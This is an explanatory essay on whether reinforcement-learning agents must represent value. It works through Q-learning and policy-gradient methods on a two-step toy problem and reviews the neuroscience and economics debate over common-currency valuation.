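# Must a reinforcement-learning agent represent value? Policy-gradient methods, value-based methods and the standard objective

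## Rewards, returns and the two families of learning method

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Unlike in supervised learning, where each example is labelled with the right response, nobody tells the learner what it should have done, and the consequences of an action may arrive long afterwards. Examples in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), include a chess player refining a feel for positions and a gazelle calf that can barely stand at birth and runs half an hour later. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use reinforcement-learning algorithms to model how animals and people learn.

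Most of these algorithms estimate *value*, the amount of future reward the learner can expect. Researchers disagree about whether a learner has to represent it. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) describe critics who doubt that brains represent value explicitly and who therefore prefer policy-gradient models, which adjust behaviour directly and seem at first sight to manage without value. Fox and Loewenstein think this appearance is misleading. The dispute depends on a few similar-sounding quantities that are easy to confuse.

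### States, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the learner, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, a description of its current situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then sends back a *reward*, a single number, along with the next state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

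A toy problem with two decisions shows how these fit together. In state S, the agent can go Left or Right. Left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Right gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, where the agent can go Up for a reward of 4 or Down for a reward of 0. Up and Down both end the episode. Right has a lower immediate reward than Left, but it is the only way to reach the reward of 4.

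What the agent tries to make large is therefore the *return*: the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment in one actual run, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the toy problem. A run that goes Right and then Up has a return from S of $0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, a run that goes Right and then Down has a return of 0, and a run that goes Left has a return of 1. An agent with a fixed policy can produce all three returns if the policy is partly random.

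Discounting keeps the sum finite when an interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. Its meaning beyond that is less settled. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) offers several interpretations. The agent may simply care less about later rewards. Or the episode may have a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at every step, so an agent that goes Right in the toy problem would have a one in ten chance of never getting to choose in B. Or the discount factor may only be a way to make learning less noisy, which best fits the usual practice of scoring trained agents without discounting.

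### Value and the Bellman equation

Value is the expected return, the average over all the runs that could follow. It comes in two forms. The value of a state, $V$, is the expected return from that state onwards. The value of an action in a state, $Q$, is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

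The subscript $\pi$ shows that both depend on the policy. Suppose the agent picks each available action half the time. The values are easiest to find by starting at the end. In B the agent gets 4 or 0 with equal chances, so $V(B) = 2$. Going Right from S gives no immediate reward and leads to B one step later, so $Q(S,\text{Right}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Going Left ends the episode with a reward of 1, so $Q(S,\text{Left}) = 1$. The value of S is the average of the two, $V(S) = 1.4$.

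The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the *advantage* of an action: how much better it is than the policy's average in that state.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Left | 1 | end | 1 | −0.4 |
| S | Right | 0 | B | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| B | Up | 4 | end | 4 | +2 |
| B | Down | 0 | end | 0 | −2 |

These numbers hold only for the half-and-half policy. If the agent always went Down in B, Right would be worth 0 and Left would be the better choice. If it always went Up, Right would be worth 3.6. Left and Right are worth the same when the agent goes Up about 28 percent of the time. The value of going Right changes across these cases because the agent behaves differently later, even though the environment stays the same.

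The calculation for S never listed the possible runs. It used $V(B)$ as a stand-in for everything that could happen after B. That shortcut is the *Bellman equation*. In words, the value of a state equals the reward the agent can expect on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever it can expect to land. In symbols,

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V_\pi(s')\,\bigr],$$

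where $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. Listing the runs gives the same answer more laboriously. Half of them go Left and return 1, a quarter return 3.6 and a quarter return 0, which averages to 1.4. The equation rests on assumptions about the environment and about how rewards add up, and the toy problem meets them by construction.

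The values are also the equation's only solution. Sutton and Barto state this for $V$, given either a discount factor below 1 or a guarantee that every episode ends, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) restates it for both $V$ and $Q$. So an agent that finds numbers satisfying the equation in every state has found the values, even if it started from guesses. Suppose the agent in the toy problem starts with both values at zero and applies the right-hand side of the equation to each state. The first pass gives $V(B) = 2$, which is correct, and $V(S) = 0.5$, which is too low because it used the initial guess of zero for B. The second pass gives $V(S) = 1.4$. Using a value estimate in place of rewards not yet observed, as this procedure does, is called *bootstrapping*.

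For the best possible policy the equation takes a slightly different form, with a maximum over actions where the average over the policy stood:

$$V_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V_*(s')\,\bigr].$$

In the toy problem this gives 4 for B and 3.6 for S.

### Learning values first

So far, the problem description has included the probabilities $p$. A learner usually doesn't know them and has only its own experience to learn from. *Value-based* methods build up value estimates from that experience, store them, and use them to choose actions.

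State values alone do not yield a policy, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*. An agent in state S can't use the fact that $V(B) = 2$ unless it also knows that Right leads to B, so it needs a model of the environment, even if that model predicts only one step ahead. An agent that stores $Q$ needs no model, because it can compare the entries for Left and Right and choose the action with the larger value.

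Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic method of this sort. After each step the agent changes one stored number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a new one made from the reward just received and the best stored value in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the agent closes. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and suppose the stored numbers are the ones in the table above. The agent goes Right from S, receives 0 and finds itself in B, where the larger entry is 4. The new estimate is $0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, the old one was 1.8, and the agent closes a tenth of the gap:

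$$Q(S,\text{Right}) \leftarrow 1.8 + 0.1 \times (3.6 - 1.8) = 1.98.$$

The agent makes this update before it chooses an action in B, so the update would be the same even if the agent then went Down and received no reward. The rule uses the maximum value in B rather than the average under the half-and-half policy, so the estimate is already moving from 1.8 towards 3.6, the value under the best policy. Expected Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning, uses the average, and with these numbers it would have left the estimate at 1.8.

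An agent that starts from a table of zeros learns more slowly. On its first trip Right and Up, the step from S to B does not change the table, since every entry for B is still zero; only $Q(B,\text{Up})$ rises, to 0.4. On the second trip, $Q(S,\text{Right})$ rises to 0.036. The effect of the reward moves back one step per visit. It may not move back at all if the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. If that agent happened to try Left first, it would have 0.1 for Left and 0 for Right, and would go Left every time after that. The usual remedy is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. The table converges to the values of the best policy as long as the agent keeps updating every state–action pair and the step size shrinks in a suitable way.

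### Learning the policy directly

*Policy-gradient* methods store a policy as adjustable parameters and change them in the direction estimated to raise the expected return. The agent needs no value estimate to choose an action, because the parameters determine the probability of each action.

The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The agent plays out an episode with its current policy. Then, for each action it took, it adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would make that action more likely in that state, with the size of the adjustment scaled by the return that followed. The rule also corrects for how often the policy picks each action, since otherwise an action could come to dominate just because it was tried often. In the toy problem, an episode of Right and Up makes the agent noticeably more likely to go Right, an episode of Left makes it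 slightly more likely to go Left, and an episode of Right and Down changes nothing because the return was zero. Any single update is unreliable, but averaged over many episodes the updates point in the direction that improves the policy, by a result called the policy-gradient theorem.

The agent often stores a numerical preference for each action, which a formula converts into a probability. A table of preferences can look much like a table of Q-values, but Sutton and Barto note that value estimates, unlike preferences, approach particular numbers. In the toy problem, Q-learning's entry for Right settles at 3.6. A policy-gradient learner's preference for Right over Left keeps growing, as far as the parameters allow, while the probability of going Right approaches one. The two agents could end up behaving almost identically.

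### Evaluating and improving

The two families share an underlying scheme, in which the agent alternates between two operations. *Policy evaluation* finds the values of the current policy, and *policy improvement* switches to any action that does better than the current one according to those values. If the agent starts with a poor policy, Left in S and Down in B, then $V(B) = 0$, so in S Right is worth 0 and Left, worth 1, looks better. The agent keeps Left in S but switches from Down to Up in B. When it evaluates the new policy, $V(B)$ is 4 and Right is worth 3.6, so it switches to Right. A third round changes nothing, and the policy is optimal.

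Sutton and Barto prove that a switch of this kind never makes the policy worse in any state, and that when no switch helps, the values satisfy the Bellman equation for the best policy. Neither evaluation nor improvement has to finish before the other starts. Sutton and Barto call any such alternation, coarse or fine, *generalized policy iteration*, and they think it describes almost all reinforcement learning. Q-learning is a clear example because each update does a small part of the evaluation, and taking the maximum improves the policy.

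Policy-gradient methods fit the scheme less obviously. Sutton and Barto describe methods that fit it as having an identifiable value function, and plain REINFORCE doesn't store one. Fox and Loewenstein read both families as instances of the scheme by counting the return from an episode as the evaluation and the change to the parameters as the improvement. On their reading, REINFORCE does have a value estimate, but a "volatile" one, which the agent uses for an update and then discards. In Q-learning, the policy is the volatile part, and the agent works it out again from the stored values whenever it has to act.

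That reading extends "value" beyond a stored table, but it would still be hard to apply to some methods. Genetic algorithms, for instance, run whole policies for long periods, keep those that collected the most reward and vary them at random. Sutton and Barto say that these methods never estimate value functions, and that their disadvantage is that they ignore what happens along the way. In the toy problem, a policy of Left in S and Up in B would get credit for choosing Up even though it never reached B.

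An agent can therefore learn from reward, and act on what it has learned, without a value function. Sutton and Barto say that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour, but they also call the central role of value estimation "arguably the most important thing that has been learned about reinforcement learning". These remarks are consistent if the first is about acting and the second about learning efficiently, but then asking whether an agent has values is not enough. In Murphy's inventory of common methods, Q-learning stores only $Q$, REINFORCE stores only a policy, and A2C stores a policy together with $V$, which it uses to train the policy. We therefore need to ask which of these quantities an agent must hold, and whether it must hold them when it acts or only while it learns.

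## What is being claimed when an agent is said to represent value

The claim that an agent represents value can mean that the agent assigns a numerical value to each good, or that it predicts its future reward. It can mean that the agent uses these numbers to choose actions, or that it needs them only to learn. Or it can mean just that the agent chooses as if it had such numbers. An agent can fit some of these descriptions and not others, and in the published dispute, writers often answer a denial of one by defending another.

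### The worth of a good and the expected return

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, deny that the brain represents economic value and uses it for choice by default. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, commonly assume that the brain first assigns a value to each option and then compares the values. By "value" Hayden and Niv mean a single number for the worth of a specific item or outcome. The number is cardinal, so it belongs to the item itself and does more than rank it against the other options. It is also in a common currency, so food, water and free time are all valued on the same scale.

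Their subject is the reward from one item or event, written $R$ in the usual notation. They say expressly that they do not mean value in the reinforcement-learning sense, which is $V$, the expected sum of future rewards. In the toy problem of the previous section, the outcome of going Up is worth 4 whatever the agent tends to do, but the value of state B depends on how often the agent goes Up.

Experiments can easily hide this difference. Many use bandit tasks, in which the subject repeatedly picks one of a few options and each pick is rewarded immediately. Expected reward and value are then the same number, as Fox and Loewenstein point out, so a signal that tracks one also tracks the other. Outside such tasks, an agent could represent either without the other. A rat that works only for water could learn its expected returns in drops, without any scale that relates water to food. An animal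 could also place every good on a single scale but never add up a sequence of goods.

The separation is less clean when the rewards are of different kinds, as Hayden and Niv concede. An agent that adds juice, rest and safety into one return must already have put them on a common scale. They accept that reinforcement-learning models presuppose a common currency in that sense. They also say that such a scale need not have the properties economists expect of it, such as transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and that some algorithms need only compare the options currently available.

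This concession seems to matter more than the space they give it suggests. It applies to REINFORCE as much as to Q-learning, since both use sums of rewards. The case for learning policies directly, in the last part of their paper, therefore gives no reason to doubt that an agent has a common scale for rewards, though it can support the narrower claim that the agent doesn't consult such a scale when it chooses an action.

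The words "by default" limit the thesis in another way. Hayden and Niv allow that the brain can calculate values when it has to, and deny only that this is its main way of deciding. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to calculate the value of either, because they will want the orange if they are thirsty and the car if they have somewhere to go. If only exact values could separate two options, the chooser can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice. Because the thesis is about how often brains calculate values, finding common-currency valuation in one task would not refute it, but this also makes the thesis much harder to establish.

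### Value for acting and value for learning

In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue against the standard model in cognitive neuroscience, in which people choose by comparing learned values for different actions. These values are expected returns, the $Q$ of the previous section. Niv is an author of both papers, and both recommend policy learning, but they deny different things. Bennett and colleagues propose policy-gradient models as a minimal model of operant behaviour, meaning behaviour that depends on its past consequences. Such models, they write, learn "without the intermediate step of value-learning", and they argue that this explains a range of behavioural and neural findings more parsimoniously. This is an argument about which model to prefer, so a brain could still contain values that the preferred model leaves out.

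Fox and Loewenstein reply that a policy-gradient agent must measure how successful an action was before it can make that action more or less likely, and that this measure is an estimate of value. (The next section gives the mathematics.) They call this estimate "volatile", and it is not available to the policy when the agent acts. A persistent estimate, like an entry in Q-learning's table, is one the agent stores and keeps correcting.

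The two sides agree about what happens inside REINFORCE but dispute whether the return from a single episode counts as a value. Under the half-and-half policy in the toy problem, going Right has a value of 1.8, but any single run that goes Right returns either 3.6 or 0. The updates still work because the return is correct on average. Bennett and colleagues are right to the extent that REINFORCE does not *learn* values, since no estimate of value inside it improves with practice. But it does *use* an estimate of value at every update, which is all that Fox and Loewenstein need for their claim.

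Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge in a footnote that some policy-gradient variants never represent value directly, even momentarily. These variants keep *eligibility traces*, running records of which actions the agent has taken in which states, from which the value can be calculated. Fox and Loewenstein set them aside because behavioural modellers rarely use them. That is reasonable in a discussion of behavioural models, but the claim that an observer could calculate a value from the agent's records is weaker than the claim that the agent represents it.

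The reply does address the original claim's use of "minimal". A value-based model may need extra free parameters to turn hidden values into actions, so a policy-gradient model can look simpler to someone fitting both to data. But a value-based agent can update after each step and then forget it, while a REINFORCE agent has to remember a whole episode. Fox and Loewenstein argue that a model of an animal includes everything the algorithm does, including storing trajectories. Whether the policy-gradient model is "lightweight" therefore depends on whether one counts parameters or memory.

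How long an estimate lasts is separate from what the agent uses it for. A critic, such as the state values that A2C stores, is persistent, but the agent uses it only to train the policy. The same is true of a simpler device, the running average that *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning* keeps in its simulations as the value for each movement target. But an agent that knew the rules of the toy problem could work out on the spot that Right is worth 3.6, go Right and forget the number. Its estimate would be volatile but would still have decided the action. So failing to find stored values would not show that value plays no part in choice.

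### Sripada's common currency

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defends a more precise version of the view that Hayden and Niv attack. He takes a common currency to be a single continuous scale on which an agent can place very different alternatives according to how good or bad it expects each to be overall. The scale must represent magnitudes, or at least the sizes of differences, so a mechanism that only ranks the options does not qualify. Neither does one that follows fixed rules or repeats whatever it has done most often.

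He then distinguishes two phases in which an agent might use this currency. In the *decision phase*, it compares its options on the scale and picks the highest. In the *learning phase*, it uses the scale to work out which actions are best, and afterwards it can act without consulting the scale. By his account, temporal-difference methods, which include Q-learning, supply values for decisions, whereas policy-gradient and actor-critic methods use values only for learning.

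Sripada has two arguments that policy-gradient learners rely on value. The first is that an optimal policy conveys information about value because it identifies the actions that maximise expected value. This argument is weak because a policy can identify the best action without indicating how good it is or how much better it is than the others, and his own definition excludes representations that leave this out. The second argument, which he calls the deeper one, concerns the cumulative rewards that drive the updates. These are magnitudes on one scale, they combine rewards from dissimilar sources such as food and safety, and they determine how far each update moves the policy. They satisfy his definition, provided the "alternatives" are settings of the policy and not the options in front of the agent.

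But it does not contradict Hayden and Niv. They deny that the brain uses economic value *for choice*, and they describe a critic that learns the values of states and uses them to train a policy. Sripada comes close to granting their point in his conclusion, where he says that opponents are right to attack the simple model in which an agent always calculates the value of its options when it decides. He instead defends a broader view on which a currency used only in learning also counts.

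From this broader view he concludes that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency, and that evidence of reinforcement learning in the brain is therefore evidence for the currency. The premise is nearly true by construction, because the framework supplies reward as a single number. A researcher who fits such an algorithm to the behavior of a monkey working for juice has supplied that number. The fit may be good evidence that the monkey learns from reward prediction errors, but an experiment with only one kind of reward doesn't test whether juice shares a scale with anything else.

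### Present but not used

An agent might also have information about the values of its options when it acts and still choose badly. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in three language models acting as agents. In one task, the model had to cross a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles, seeing only the adjacent cells at each step. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the model's internal activity, to predict how good each of the four moves was. In 34 to 58 percent of the situations evaluated, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move and the model did not. The reverse happened in less than 2 percent.

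The probe's target in the grid was the length of the shortest remaining path on the map seen so far. This differs from an expected return, which depends on what the model is likely to do next, because these models often went round in loops instead of taking the shortest path. In a second task, a simulated shopping site, Luo and colleagues did estimate returns, by letting the model continue 40 times from each candidate product. The gap persisted, with the probe right and the model wrong in about 40 to 44 percent of cases, and the reverse in 8 to 13 percent.

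A successful probe shows that a linear reader can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it. Luo and colleagues therefore also altered the model's activity. Changes along the probe's own direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. Changes along a different direction, learned from how activity varies when action values differ, affected the choices more reliably. When they used these changes to steer the smallest model towards the moves the probe rated highest, its success on 100 test grids rose from 14 to 30 percent. The claim that an agent represents value therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that it uses value to choose, even when both are about the same moment.

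### Describing choices and explaining them

When economists say that people maximise utility, they may be describing only people's choices. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, contrasts this traditional notion of utility, a mathematical representation of preferences inferred from choices, with the claim that specific neural areas literally compute utility. Hayden and Niv cite Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry but doesn't need to have mastered it. They complain that neuroeconomists generally assume that what these "as if" theories describe really exists in the brain. Sripada makes the same distinction when he calls his common currency *mechanistic*, meaning that it generates preferences, whereas the *axiomatic* utility of economics only reflects them.

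Neither kind of claim implies the other. A trained policy-gradient agent in the toy problem goes Right and then Up every time, so an observer could describe its behaviour perfectly as maximising return, though it stores no returns. A mechanism can also compute values and still make choices that no utility function fits. For example, if an agent reliably chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, a utility function would have to give A a higher value than itself, which is impossible.

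Sripada illustrates the point with a hiring decision. Candidate A has the better personality, B has the better work ethic, and employers like them about equally. Adding a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, substantially reduces the choices for A and leaves those for B mostly unchanged. No fixed set of values would produce this pattern. Sripada explains it with multi-attribute decision field theory, a model in which attention moves at random between attributes while evidence for each option builds up. B gains when attention is on work ethic, while A and S both gain when it is on personality and, with some noise in the process, split the wins between them. The model adds up the evidence on a scale of value, and the inconsistency comes from the process that supplies the evidence.

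Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, take such inconsistencies as a sign that no universal scale exists. They think people compare options by "covering values", standards that apply in a particular context. In their hiring example, one candidate has an h-index (a measure of citations) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and another has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. A committee can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown hold that there is no further scale on which a 22-point lead in h-index could outweigh a 3-point lead in teaching.

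Sripada answers that Walasek and Brown's criticism applies only to the axiomatic theory. He is right that context effects do not rule out a mechanistic scale. But Walasek and Brown also explicitly deny that there is a *psychological* scale, and they list models of the kind he relies on among those that assume one. His model adds an advantage in personality to an advantage in work ethic, which is the step they object to. It shows that a common scale is compatible with inconsistent choices, but not that the scale exists.

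### Choosing by heuristics

Hayden and Niv rest much of their case on heuristics, simple procedures that reach a choice without computing an overall value for any option. In the *priority heuristic*, the chooser compares the options on one dimension, stops if that comparison decides the choice, and otherwise moves on to the next dimension. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents, find them similar and then compare neighbourhoods, without combining the two into a score. Hayden and Niv report that this procedure accounts for several intransitive patterns of choice and for many of the oddities in choices between gambles that motivated prospect theory, the leading value-based theory of risky choice.

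Hayden and Niv also discuss the St Petersburg game, the puzzle that gave rise to the idea of utility. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss it takes. The expected winnings are infinite, yet people will not pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra unit of money adds less subjective value than the last. According to Hayden and Niv, a decline steep enough to explain this game does not fit people's choices elsewhere, and heuristic accounts match the data better.

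Their best example of choosing well without full valuation may be a swarm of bees looking for a hive. Potential sites differ in about 20 attributes. A scout samples three or four of these attributes, estimates them poorly and signals her verdict to the others. The swarm then reaches its choice mostly through positive feedback among the bees. The signal correlates only weakly with a site's overall value, and no bee computes that value.

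This shows that a theory of choice can do without economic value, but not that people do. For evidence about how people choose, Hayden and Niv cite laboratory studies in which participants could choose what information to uncover. Participants tended to look at one attribute across all the options before moving to the next attribute, whereas an agent that valued one option at a time would look at all the attributes of one option before moving to the next option. But decision field theory also compares options attribute by attribute, and it ends with a common scale. So the order in which people look up information doesn't seem to be enough to settle whether they use economic value.

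Sripada accepts that people use heuristics everywhere and asks how they select one. He draws on a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which people learn how much each strategy is worth in each kind of problem, given how accurate it is and how long it takes. The model did better than three simpler accounts of strategy selection across four learning scenarios. On this account, people assign values to strategies, select one, and use it to choose an option. Sripada adds that the priority heuristic still requires a value for each individual attribute, since the person using it has to judge whether a difference is big enough to stop at.

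He makes the same argument about conflicts between systems in the brain. Suppose a planning system rates option A at 12 and B at 4, while a system trained by policy gradients recommends B without rating either option. The outputs are in different formats, but the brain could still learn how much reward it gets from following each system. As evidence, he cites experiments by Kool and colleagues, who found that higher stakes make people plan more only where planning improves their results.

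Sripada's argument addresses a different question from Hayden and Niv's in two ways. First, their claim is about how people choose between goods, and Sripada concedes that someone using a heuristic does not make that choice directly on the basis of value. Second, the worth of a strategy, learned from the consequences of using it, is much closer to an expected return than to the price of an orange. If the evidence on strategy selection holds up, he does refute the broader claim that value has no role anywhere in heuristic choice. However, he calls the overall evidence for such higher-level valuation "certainly not decisive".

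The table lists the separate claims with the kind of evidence that each would need.

| Claim | What would make it true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The brain uses economic value for choice by default (Hayden and Niv deny this) | In most choices, the brain places each good on one cardinal scale and compares the positions | Choices between dissimilar goods; brain signals that add up when goods combine |
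| Agents choose by comparing learned action values (Bennett and colleagues prefer a model without this step) | The agent has an estimate of return for each action, and changing the estimate changes the choice | Behaviour on which value learners and policy learners differ; interventions on the estimates |
| Policy-gradient agents need value for learning (Fox and Loewenstein; Sripada) | Each update depends on an estimate of return, even one that the agent then discards | The learning rule itself; for animals, signals at the time of learning |
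| Value selects the strategy or system that makes the choice (Sripada) | The agent learns what each strategy pays and picks strategies accordingly | Changes of strategy when costs and benefits change |
| The agent chooses as if it maximised value | Some utility function fits all its choices | Choices alone; preference cycles and context effects count against it |

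## Where value enters a policy-gradient update

Fox and Loewenstein rest their claim that policy-gradient agents need value on the policy-gradient theorem, a formula for the direction in which an agent should move its parameters to raise its expected return. The formula contains $Q$, but whether the agent has to hold an estimate of $Q$ depends on how it computes the update. The toy problem is small enough to follow every step of that computation.

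### The policy-gradient theorem

Suppose the agent stores one number for each action in each state, a preference $\theta_{s,a}$, and turns the preferences into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_{s,b}}}.$$

Equal preferences give the half-and-half policy. Raising the preference for one action makes that action more likely at the expense of the others in the same state. The exact rate is

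$$\frac{\partial \pi(b \mid s)}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \pi(b \mid s)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid s)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Under the half-and-half policy, a small increase in the preference for Right raises the probability of Right by a quarter of that amount and lowers the probability of Left by the same quarter.

The quantity to raise is the expected return from the start, $J = V(S)$. With $p_R$ for the probability of going Right in S and $p_U$ for the probability of going Up in B, it is

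$$J = (1 - p_R) \times 1 + p_R \times 0.9 \times p_U \times 4.$$

When $p_R$ and $p_U$ are both one half, this gives 1.4, as before. At that point, $J$ rises with $p_R$ at the rate $3.6\,p_U - 1 = 0.8$. Since $p_R$ rises at a quarter of the rate of the preference for Right, the slope of $J$ with respect to that preference is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$.

Writing $J$ out like this took knowledge of every reward and of where each action leads, which the agent doesn't have. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) put the slope into a form that an agent can estimate from experience. Their proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is the average of its action values, $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$. A change in the parameters can alter this average by changing the action probabilities or by changing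 the action values. With $\nabla$ for the list of slopes with respect to all the parameters, the product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \bigl[\nabla \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

An action value consists of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The parameters have no influence on what a given action pays or on where it leads. They can change $Q(s,a)$ only by changing what the agent does afterwards, so

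$$\nabla Q(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla V(s').$$

The slope at one state is therefore a local term plus the discounted slopes at the states that follow it. Each of those splits in the same way, and so on to the end of the episode. What remains is a sum of local terms, one for each state:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a), \qquad d(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

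This is the policy-gradient theorem. The weight $d(s)$ measures how often the agent reaches a state, with later visits counting for less. In the toy problem it is 1 for S and $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for B. Sutton and colleagues point out that the gradient has no separate term for how a change in policy changes these weights. The agent visits B more often when it goes Right more often, but $Q(S,\text{Right})$ already includes what happens in B.

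For a softmax policy, the derivative given earlier turns the theorem into

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr].$$

For Right in S this is $1 \times 0.5 \times (1.8 - 1.4) = 0.2$, the same as the direct calculation. For Up in B it is $0.45 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 2) = 0.45$.

The bracket is the advantage, so the exact policy gradient depends on how much better one action is than another in the same state, not on what either is worth in absolute terms. If Left and Right were both worth 100 more in S, $V(S)$ would also be 100 higher and the slope would still be 0.2. This supports a remark by Hayden and Niv that some reinforcement-learning algorithms need only evaluations relative to the current options.

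### One observed return in place of Q

The agent still doesn't know $Q$. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. With that substitution, the sum over actions becomes an average over the actions that the agent actually takes, and the agent can estimate an average by sampling. REINFORCE does this with one run at a time, and uses the observed return where the theorem has $Q$:

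$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\,G_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ comes from the state weights $d(s)$. Fox and Loewenstein leave it out of the version they print, which gives later states somewhat more influence. The average slope for Up in B would then be 0.5 instead of 0.45, and nothing would change in S, where $t = 0$.

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) calls the last factor the "characteristic eligibility" of a parameter. For a softmax policy, it is $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$ for the preference of the chosen action $a$ and $-\pi(b \mid s)$ for the preference of each other action $b$. In S, the eligibility of the preference for Right is therefore +0.5 when the agent goes Right and −0.5 when it goes Left. The table shows the update to that preference in each of the three possible runs,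 leaving out the step size. The last column shows what the update would be if the agent used the immediate reward in S instead of the return.

| Run | Probability | Return from S | Eligibility of Right | Update with return | Update with immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, Up | 0.25 | 3.6 | +0.5 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Right, Down | 0.25 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
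| Average | | | | +0.2 | −0.25 |

No single run produces an update of 0.2, and the agent never computes the value of going Right, which is 1.8. (The 1.8 in the table is half of 3.6.) The average update is still correct. Williams proved that, in general, the average update points toward higher expected reward, and stressed that the agent achieves this without explicitly computing an estimate of the gradient.

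One can also write the same average without $Q$. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) compares two versions of the update. The first uses the action values of the theorem. The second multiplies the total return of a whole run by the slope of the log-probability of that run, so every action gets credit for all the rewards in the run, including those that came before it. The two versions are equal on average. Suppose Right gave a reward of 1 immediately. The second version would credit that 1 to the later choice of Up, but it would credit Down equally whenever the agent went Down, so the unearned credit would average out.

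So the appearance of $Q$ in the theorem can't settle whether an agent must represent value. The theorem specifies the average update, and an algorithm can achieve that average in more than one way.

### Why immediate reward is not enough

In the last column, the agent ends up going Left for a return of 1 when 3.6 was available. Going Left always lowers the preference for Right, and going Right leaves it unchanged because the immediate reward is zero, so no amount of training raises it. The agent may discover on its visits to B that Up is much better than Down, but this doesn't affect what it does in S.

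Fox and Loewenstein state the general point that an agent will usually learn a suboptimal policy if the immediate reward is used in place of the return. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* gives a plainer example, in which an animal must perform a chain of correct actions before it gets any reward. If it learns from immediate reward alone, it learns only the last step. Every earlier correct action seems just as bad as a mistake, because both take effort and neither brings immediate reward. The paper proposes conditioned reinforcement as a remedy, in which a state that leads to reward becomes rewarding in itself, so that value spreads back along the chain. The state's learned value is a stored estimate, much like the entry for B in a value learner's table, though conditioned reinforcement is only one possible remedy.

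In a bandit task the problem disappears, because an action's expected reward and its value are the same. If the experiment consists of many choices in a row, the later rewards are on average the same whichever option the subject picked, so they add an equal amount to the value of every action and cancel in the advantage. The toy problem becomes a bandit if going Right ends the episode. Left is then the correct answer, and the update with immediate reward is correct.

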